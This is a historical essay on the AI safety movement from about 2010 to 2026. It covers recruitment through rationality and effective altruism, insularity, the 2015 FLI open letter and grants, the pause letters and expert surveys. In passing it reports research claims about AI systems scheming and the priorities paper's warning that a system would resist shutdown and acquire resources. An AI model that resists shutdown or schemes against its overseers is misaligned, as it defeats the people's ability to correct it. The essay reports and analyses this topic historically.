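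This is good evidence about how the community worked in the early 2020s, when it had far more money than in the decade before. It is less useful for judging how unusual the community was. A study that begins with the grants of a donor committed to effective altruism is likely to find many effective altruists, and may miss university researchers who never applied. Ahmed and her colleagues also described one community in depth instead of comparing it with others, so their findings can't show that AI safety was more inward-looking than fields such as string theory or AI ethics.

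Ahmed raised a different objection to indirect outreach in the interview. She recommended the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a public form of effective altruism, concerned with causes such as animal welfare, from a core concerned with more contested ideas such as extinction by AI. On this account, people join because of the attractive causes and encounter the contested ideas later. Yudkowsky was fairly open about his intentions, which he called a "not-so-hidden agenda" in 2009, and more than half of effective altruists surveyed in 2014 already supported work on AI or other long-term problems. Still, a student who joined a group to raise money for mosquito nets might not have known any of this, and organisers who did know should have told them.

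### The charge of insularity

Recruiters looking for people who reason well can easily end up selecting people who agree with them. Muehlhauser thought that readers of the Sequences were better recruits because they were more likely to do useful things after hearing the case for reducing existential risk. By that standard, someone who followed every step of the case, decided that it proved little about real machines and went back to computer vision would have looked like a failure. Those who stayed were often judging the arguments of the same person who had taught them how to judge arguments. They might still have been right, but their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

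One mistake that survived for years shows the risk. Around the end of the decade, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, pointed out that the classic arguments often failed to separate the claim that AI would jump suddenly to the human level from the claim that human-level AI would jump suddenly to superintelligence. Evidence for the second claim doesn't support the first. Garfinkel belonged to the community, so it was capable of correcting its own errors, but newcomers had long been reading these arguments as their introduction to the subject.

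Critics also object to how closely people in the field are connected. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who live with, date and employ one another. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Individually sensible decisions like this can add up to keep outsiders out without anyone intending it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work the article describes.

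Dependence on a few donors has practical dangers too. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund closed, and projects across effective altruism lost funding they had been counting on.

Writing for insiders also had a drawback. In 2023, David Krueger, the AI professor who had argued with his colleagues in Montreal, reported that safety researchers outside universities told him they didn't publish in the usual places because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, or were too busy. Some language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally, keep rediscovering published methods. MIRI had found in 2013 that the problems it was researching overlapped with published work.

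A closed group may also interpret its results too generously. In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and several colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years earlier to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers had badly wanted the animals to talk and read too much into their gestures. Summerfield and his colleagues took the danger from AI seriously and wanted better experiments. They noted that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors, most of whom already expected superintelligence soon.

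In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or test of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations properly. The sample was very small, one person classified every paper, and there was no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which other teams often don't replicate either.

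The last part of the charge is that the community's manner drove academics away. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them had regarded it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. LessWrong added to the suspicion, since a professor who went there to read about alignment might also find posts on transhumanism or on bargaining with imaginary AIs. Open Philanthropy had made a similar complaint about MIRI's manner in 2016. But it is hard to tell whether the manner or the message put academics off, since Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had reacted to his fears in much the same way, although he was a student in their own laboratory.

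### What can be said in its defence

The best defence of recruiting through rationality and effective altruism is that the early community had few alternatives. Oxford and Cambridge had places for philosophers and strategists, but students who wanted to do technical work had almost nowhere to go. MIRI wrote in 2014 that it was the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. People who couldn't find supervisors, journals or government grants for their subject built forums and looked for private donors. This defence is weaker for the years after 2016, because by then Russell's centre had opened at Berkeley and safety papers were appearing at the main machine learning workshops.

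A more recent argument for not waiting for peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time when new models appear constantly. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers online before review, and overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT. The delay is a good reason for someone testing the latest model in 2026 not to wait for a journal, but it is a much weaker excuse for the habits of the early 2010s, because three months would not have made MIRI's theorems outdated.

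Defenders also say that forums produce quicker and franker criticism than journals do. This is partly supported by how the Singularity Institute's leaders answered Karnofsky's critique at length on LessWrong. Few academic organisations have responded to a hostile review so openly. But Karnofsky already shared their concern about existential risk, and a sociologist or a sceptical engineer had much less reason to argue with strangers on the site. The Alignment Forum was even harder to join, because people had to earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment wasn't enough.

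Some important researchers came by other routes, or took the usual route and then disagreed with the people who had brought them in. Russell's work on learning rewards from behaviour began before the Singularity Institute existed, and Christiano rejected MIRI's plan after helping with its early mathematics. Many researchers had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they did not all reach the same conclusions. The community agreed more about the urgency of the problem than about how to make AI safe, and shared recruitment was most likely to have influenced the belief that the problem was urgent.

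There is also some evidence that research fields are normally inward-looking. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 73.5 per cent of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety specialist, while the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. AI ethics was nearly as inward-looking even though it had recruited largely through universities, without a Harry Potter story or a movement of its own. The study also placed about half of the researchers with two or more papers in neither camp, because their work used the vocabulary of both.

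The comparison probably makes AI safety look better than it should. Roytburg and Miller counted only papers in conference proceedings from 2020 to 2025, so they left out people who published only on forums, the people critics have in mind. Still, the comparison suggests that recruiting through rationality and effective altruism can't fully explain the divide.

Recruiting through rationality and effective altruism probably helped on balance in the first half of the decade. MIRI had little money and no academic standing, its talks achieved almost nothing, and the people it found this way did much of the early work. The harm is easier to see later, when more outsiders were willing to listen but found a community with its own vocabulary, websites and friendships. Nobody knows how many good researchers looked at it and left. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs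 new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years in the 2020s. Powerful language models had made the subject respectable by then, so the same people might not have come in 2012, but the rise shows that the field could attract far more people than the readers of one author's essays.

Indirect outreach also did little to prepare the community for politics. It was a way to find a few unusual researchers, who could prove theorems without public support. *AI extreme risk philanthropic sector* contrasts this "elite-led project" with the movements on climate change and animal welfare, which presented their causes as social problems early on. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that a technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. By then MIRI had reversed its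 2013 decision to leave public outreach to others.

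## Whether public warnings helped the field

MIRI gave up most of its public outreach in 2013, shortly before other people began telling the public a great deal about superintelligence. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI might end humanity, and Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence became a bestseller. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spoke to AI researchers much more calmly, about the benefits of AI and the useful research they could do. Several people used both the alarming and the calmer message within a few months, so it is hard to say what either achieved alone.

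### The warnings of 2014

In April 2014 Hawking, Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article prompted by a new film about a superintelligent machine. The *Independent* ran it in May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Hawking's name in the headline. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". They said creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks.

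In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked readers to imagine a message from an advanced alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but the four scientists thought people were treating AI in roughly this way. They knew of little serious research outside four small non-profit institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

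MIRI had found this kind of direct outreach nearly useless. MIRI's argument had hardly changed, but now the world's most famous physicist, a Nobel laureate and the co-author of the standard AI textbook were making it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for the danger, appeared that summer. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) called the book dense and not especially original, but thought its achievement was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. Bostrom's admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, and Bill Gates recommended it. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom had relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's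 *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the book was influential because it explained the danger clearly, and that Etzioni had not addressed that explanation.

Most people heard about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* secondhand. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at a symposium at MIT, he called AI probably the "biggest existential threat", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. He compared its developers to the man in a horror story who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. Musk also wanted some regulatory oversight, but the demon comparison got more attention. His audience heard Bostrom's conclusion in a sentence, without his reasoning or his many hedges.

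### A private meeting in Puerto Rico

Tegmark had helped write the April article, but he took a different approach with AI researchers. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which Jaan Tallinn partly funded. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the conference admitted no journalists and that nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore take superintelligence seriously there without attracting sensational press coverage.

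The organisers also chose the order of subjects carefully. The first afternoon was about jobs and the economy. The next morning's speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI, and were told to leave the question of what would happen then until later. Bostrom and Musk did not speak until that afternoon, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" This was the subject most likely to divide the participants, who by then had spent a day and a half together, including long breaks on the beach. The last morning was about law and ethics.

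Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights. By Bostrom's session, he said, the attendees were ready to listen. Yudkowsky sat on a panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. Ryan Calo, the law professor who later argued that talk of superintelligence could distract policymakers, gave one of the opening talks.

The organisers were only partly responsible for the researchers' openness. A panel of AI researchers that discussed similar questions in 2009 had ended up sceptical, but deep learning transformed the field between that meeting and the one in Puerto Rico. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who went to Puerto Rico, said that describing the content of a picture would need another round of basic research lasting at least 20 years. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio doubted that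 the program understood the pictures, but experts who had recently been surprised by such advances had some reason to listen to people who expected more of them.

### What the open letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), at the conference and published it the following week. Its four paragraphs describe the progress of AI, predict that AI's effect on society will grow, and recommend more research on making it "robust and beneficial". The letter's plainest statement of the problem is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence", and the closest it comes to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls".

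Part of the letter came almost word for word from the April article. Both contain a sentence about how much people might achieve once AI has magnified human intelligence. The article includes an end to war, disease and poverty among the possible achievements, then warns that creating AI might be the last event in human history. The letter leaves out war and goes on to recommend research. All four people who wrote the article signed the letter, according to a newsletter from the University of Georgia (2015).

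The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January. More than 11,000 eventually signed. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk were among them, and so were Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who thought people like the first three were exaggerating. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and all three founders of DeepMind also signed. *2015*, FLI's review of the year (Conn, 2015), reported that essentially all of the roughly 80 people at the conference had signed by its end.

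They could agree because signing the letter committed them to so little. It meant supporting more research, which researchers rarely oppose, and nobody had to stop anything, accept a rule or state a view about superintelligence. They could also sign for opposite reasons. Tegmark told *Bloomberg* that he was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging AI's reputation. The first group could sign to get the problem studied, and the second to show that responsible scientists already had it under control.

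The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what the signers believed. LeCun was still arguing against Bostrom's fears in 2019, which he could do without retracting his signature.

### Loss of control, near the end

The letter came with a longer document of the same name, later published as a paper. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) begins with jobs, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It mentions that automation might worsen inequality along lines of race, class and gender, a concern that AI ethics researchers soon took up.

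They then divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification: how to prove that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't still do things nobody wants.
- Security: how to stop outsiders from tampering with the system.
- Control: how people can correct a badly built system once it is running.

The second half of the document considered the same four problems for AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks. On the last, loss of control, Russell and colleagues warned that a system pursuing a task would naturally resist being switched off or given a new purpose, and that many goals would also lead it to acquire resources. They recommended MIRI's work on corrigibility. Their warning contains the main steps of the argument in *Superintelligence*, but not its conclusion that the result could be extinction.

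Russell and colleagues quoted other people on the possibility that a superintelligence might threaten humanity. One passage came from the 2009 panel, which doubted there would be an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. The other came from a long-term study of AI at Stanford and raised, but did not answer, the question of whether such "dystopic outcomes" were possible. Russell and colleagues argued that a modest investment in research didn't require a high probability of success in building such machines, just as people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down.

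David Krueger, then a student in Montreal, told his research group that the document lacked urgency, probably because its authors wanted wider support. He thought it showed how little anyone understood about almost every topic relevant to the danger. He wanted a change in what most AI researchers worked on, rather than some extra research. He considered political change an even bigger priority, because he thought competition would push countries and companies to use powerful AI whatever the long-term risk. But he defended the document against the claim that it had nothing to do with superintelligence, and quoted its passage about shutdown to his colleagues.

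Krueger's guess about the motive fits what Tegmark said about common ground. But the omission meant that a reader of the letter alone could not have learned how worried some of its organisers were. Some of the publicity went further and reassured readers. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, published an account that called human-level AI potentially the most transformative invention in history and added, "Luckily, we're still decades away, or possibly even centuries." The account gave this as a reason to start work early, but a reader could easily conclude that there was no hurry.

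Still, Krueger's more urgent version would probably have had far fewer signatures from AI researchers. Bostrom made a similar compromise when he spoke to an audience of them at the Royal Society in London later that year. According to Khatchadourian, he avoided talk of existential risk and began by assuring them that it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. This was tactful, but it was also sincere, since Bostrom had once belonged to a movement that looked forward to superintelligence.

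### Musk's ten million dollars

At the end of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research, citing the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." They had not used the word "safety", but the letter gave him a list of respected people who might do the work, which his own warnings could not. He offered the money because he had become afraid of AI, months before he saw the letter, but the letter helps to explain why researchers were willing to take it. Khatchadourian noticed that they applied for Musk's money instead of mocking him.

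Musk's gift was nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI received almost 300 applications and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over up to three years. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the $7 million, and FLI kept $4 million of Musk's money for later. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a new policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, whose title shows how the press treated the subject, mentions $136,000 for a study of how people could keep meaningful control over AI weapons.

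Other teams worked on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, on getting AI to explain its decisions, and on the economic effects of AI. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. AI Impacts received one of the smaller grants, $49,310, which was enough to help keep one part-time researcher for another year, according to Grace (2015) in *New funding for AI Impacts*. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American AI association, had a project on systems that notice when they can't cope with a new situation. He described this as a change from AI's traditional work on problems where designers had anticipated what might happen.

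Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the best evidence of what the money achieved. After a year and a half, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, including Jacob Steinhardt's at ICML in 2016.

These totals don't show how much of the work was new. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the priorities document and helped run the programme before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising to him and probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done something similar anyway. By this count, about a third of the 37 projects were clearly good value.

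Dewey had not examined the projects in depth, and he was judging a programme he had helped to run. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics would describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. That was a predictable result of a letter so broad that almost anyone could sign it. Many of the grants were small, averaging around $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would have expected one graduate student to cost.

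The letter may have had a larger effect through government funding. It was part of the reason an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, contacted Russell. Russell then argued for including language similar to the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over public funding than it had thought. The letter would have been more useful than a remark about demons to an official looking for a reputable scientist to consult.

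### Asilomar and *Slaughterbots*

FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their research. Participants discussed a long list of proposed principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants. Several were about fairness, privacy and shared prosperity. Others called for planning for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and for strict safety measures on systems able to improve themselves. Hassabis, LeCun and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI all signed the principles.

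Two years earlier FLI had avoided the word "risk" altogether, so the calm approach had not permanently prevented discussion of the subject. The approach may have helped researchers get used to it. But in the meantime DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, which probably also made long-term risks easier to discuss.

*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a panel at Asilomar where nine people were asked in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes. Musk said no, and people laughed because everyone in the room knew he thought it was possible.

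The principles were not binding. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Six years later, Tegmark complained that AI companies were in a "race to the bottom".

Later in 2017, FLI tried to alarm the public about a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with Russell, opens with a businessman on stage demonstrating a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into a dummy's skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to ask for a ban on such weapons. FLI and its allies showed the film to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online.

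Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, objected that governments were not mass-producing drones to murder civilians, that people could defend themselves against small drones, and that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists. Russell and his colleagues replied that terrorists could get large numbers of such weapons only if somebody mass-produced them, which a treaty could prevent. This argument was more productive than most arguments about superintelligence, because both sides could point to existing drones. It did not lead to a ban, and by the end of 2019 the Geneva talks had produced only a list of non-binding principles.

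### Irritation and a billionaires' quarrel

Many AI researchers disliked the warnings. Etzioni called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that it was really a religion, and that people don't like to criticise others' religions. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to "alarmists" about AI, including Musk and Hawking. Its president, Rob Atkinson, accepted that it was reasonable to ask for safe AI, but said, "The problem is their tone scares people" (ITIF 2016).

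The Future of Life Institute had already answered the nominations in December 2015. It wrote that its goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that the research continued by keeping AI beneficial. It added that if Alan Turing, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning.

Researchers were willing to support alarming language about a danger they believed in. In July 2015 FLI published another open letter, which warned of a global arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun and Etzioni. A gentler tone could therefore make talk of superintelligence less annoying to sceptics, but it couldn't convince them that the danger was real.

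Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg began in private. On 19 November 2014, Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with LeCun and several others from Facebook, and they tried to convince Musk he was wrong. According to LeCun, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

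The argument became public in July 2017. In a live video, Zuckerberg called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", because it could delay benefits such as safer cars and better medical care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Neither man added anything to the arguments that researchers had been having for years, and the exchange encouraged people to side with one man or the other. Hassabis, whose company was closer than either man's to building general AI, thought both views were extreme.

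The debate was also heated among experts. At a conference organised by Amazon in March 2018, Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris that the danger was "something you have made up". Etzioni then took the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes. He said worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

Khatchadourian thought the polarised atmosphere also made it hard for researchers to take a middle position in public. This harm is real but hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no record. Krueger saw the press coverage more favourably. He thought that although it annoyed researchers in Montreal, they discussed the danger only because the newspapers had made them feel they had to defend themselves.

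The irritation did not stop the field from growing. The main conferences accepted safety workshops in 2016, and by 2018 both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams. Dafoe, who by then directed AI governance research at FHI, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Bostrom's writing was also among the influences later recruits credited most often. The warnings probably helped with all of this, though better AI would have made the subject more respectable even without them.

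### Whether alarm sped up AI

A more serious charge is that people who feared advanced AI helped to build it sooner. DeepMind is the earliest example. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with a talk Hassabis gave at MIRI's Singularity Summit in August 2010. He and Legg used the visit to meet Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn invested too, and both men also donated to MIRI.

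Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Musk about the danger of AI. *The control key* (2023), an article in *Time*, describes his visit to Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of threats. Musk then invested about $5 million in DeepMind. Silicon UK reported that he later said he put money into AI to keep "an eye on what's going on" and not to make a profit.

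These investments show that the small community around MIRI helped DeepMind when few other investors would have paid for an attempt at general AI. But they came from private contacts, years before the public warnings of 2014, so they aren't evidence that warning the public had this effect.

OpenAI was different, because its founders acted directly on the fear that Bostrom and Musk had spread. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. Many of the emails in which the founders planned OpenAI became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against it. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".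 The next month he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

The later emails are mostly about rivalry. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he feared what would happen if it won. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent a dictatorship based on general AI. They objected that the control he wanted over the company could let him become the dictator.

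By OpenAI's account, Musk gave it less than $45 million. Even if he gave somewhat less than that, he spent several times more on a laboratory trying to build advanced AI than on FLI's research into making it safe. His reasoning had some merit, since if someone was bound to build a superintelligence, it mattered who did so. But every other group that trusted itself more than its rivals could make the same argument. It persuaded the founders of Anthropic, who left OpenAI, and Musk himself, who started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

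In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to tease a prominent critic, but his claims about DeepMind and OpenAI fit the other evidence.

Nobody can say how much the warnings sped up AI development. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already hiring deep learning researchers for commercial reasons, and the network design behind modern language models came from Google in 2017. Some researchers would have continued whatever they believed about the danger. At the Royal Society in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too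 sweet".

OpenAI still made a difference. It trained much larger language models than its competitors thought worthwhile, and the success of ChatGPT pushed them to release their own models. Without the fear of superintelligence, Musk would have had little reason to fund a rival to Google, so the warnings probably made powerful AI arrive sooner by some amount. OpenAI also did important safety research in its early years, including the 2017 experiment with DeepMind on learning from human preferences. Whether this work outweighed the loss of time depends on how much safety research would have been done in that time, which is also unknown.

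### From research to a pause

In 2015 FLI had denied that it wanted to slow AI research, but in March 2023 it published a new letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, who had registered xAI two weeks before. No laboratory paused. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, and blamed the competition between them. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes another drawback, a growing conflict over identity between people worried about AI's existing harms and people worried about future ones.

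That May, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger says he initiated. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter, signed this one. The table compares the main public statements.

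| Statement | Danger it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | More research |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | An arms race | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Catastrophic and existential risks, among others | Planning, caution and cooperation |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months |
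| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | That the risk be a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Extinction, among others | A ban on developing superintelligence |

The executives were willing to warn of extinction as long as nobody asked them to stop work. Hassabis did sign the weapons letter, which asked for a ban, but DeepMind had already made Google promise not to use its work for military purposes. For people who believed in the danger and were building AI, what a request made them give up seems to have mattered more than its tone. FLI's careful wording won LeCun's signature on the mild letter of 2015 and the Asilomar principles, but it did not change his mind, and in 2023 he still publicly rejected the fear of extinction.

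MIRI returned to public communication at about the same time. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, and that MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. It had also been surprised by how sensibly the public and politicians reacted to the danger in 2023. That year, an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide halt was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. One MIRI researcher disagreed with the new strategy and argued that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and the laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

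This raises the question of whether MIRI should have spoken to the public all along. The reception of Hawking and Bostrom in 2014 suggests that many people would have listened even then, at least to someone famous. But MIRI had few famous supporters in 2013, and Bourgon linked the change in public attitudes to the release of ChatGPT. In 2014 readers had to take the possibility of powerful AI on trust, but by 2023 anyone with a phone could talk to a program that passed university exams. Those who gave warnings in the 2010s had also asked mainly for research, which a few donors could pay for, whereas a worldwide halt needs governments to act with the support of voters.

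In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international treaty to prevent it. Their book was shorter and much blunter than Bostrom's, and was also a bestseller. Some readers who shared the fear thought Yudkowsky and Soares were too certain. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found their arguments for near-certain catastrophe weak. That autumn more than 100,000 people signed FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development, but the leading laboratories were still training more powerful models at the end of the year.

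## What AI researchers believed, according to surveys

Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were famous, but none of them did AI research, which gave sceptics an easy reply. In May 2015 the computer scientist Ramez Naam made it in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, where he quoted Oren Etzioni and other researchers who dismissed the danger. Scott Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of prestigious researchers who had repeatedly spoken or written in support of concerns about AI risk. The field had thousands of members, so either side could find names to list, and learning which view was common required asking researchers who hadn't already volunteered an opinion.

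### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this. They also assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "existential catastrophe". The table gives the median year for a 50 per cent chance and the average probability of the two worst outcomes combined.

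| Group | Replies | Response rate | Even chance by | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 31% |

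Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences that the two had organised or hosted, and many of these people were committed to building general AI. The Greek and most-cited groups, who mostly did technical work, put the chance at about one in five. They put the chance of catastrophe at only 6 and 8 per cent, compared with 18 and 24 per cent in the conference groups. Even the lower figures are high for researchers judging the original goal of their own field. Such worry was not new. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on a machine takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

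Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had spoken at the first conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many of the people who didn't respond agreed with him, the published dates were too early. Müller and Bostrom therefore sent personal emails to 28 non-respondents, pressing them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines sooner than their colleagues did. Three replies are too few to show what non-respondents thought, and people who answer after repeated requests may differ from those who never answer. The invitation had also mentioned that Bostrom would use the answers in *Superintelligence*, which may have discouraged people who disliked the subject from responding.

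### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In March 2016 the American AI association AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers whom the association has honoured for long and significant work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

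- In the next 10 years: 0 per cent
- In 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- Never: 25 per cent

That September Etzioni published the results with the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. 92.5 per cent of the fellows had chosen one of the last two answers, and he described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

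Nobody asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. The headline follows from their answers only if people see no threat in anything they expect to be more than 25 years away. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have ticked "more than 25 years" whether they thought it would probably kill everyone or would cure every disease. So would someone who expected it in the year 3000.

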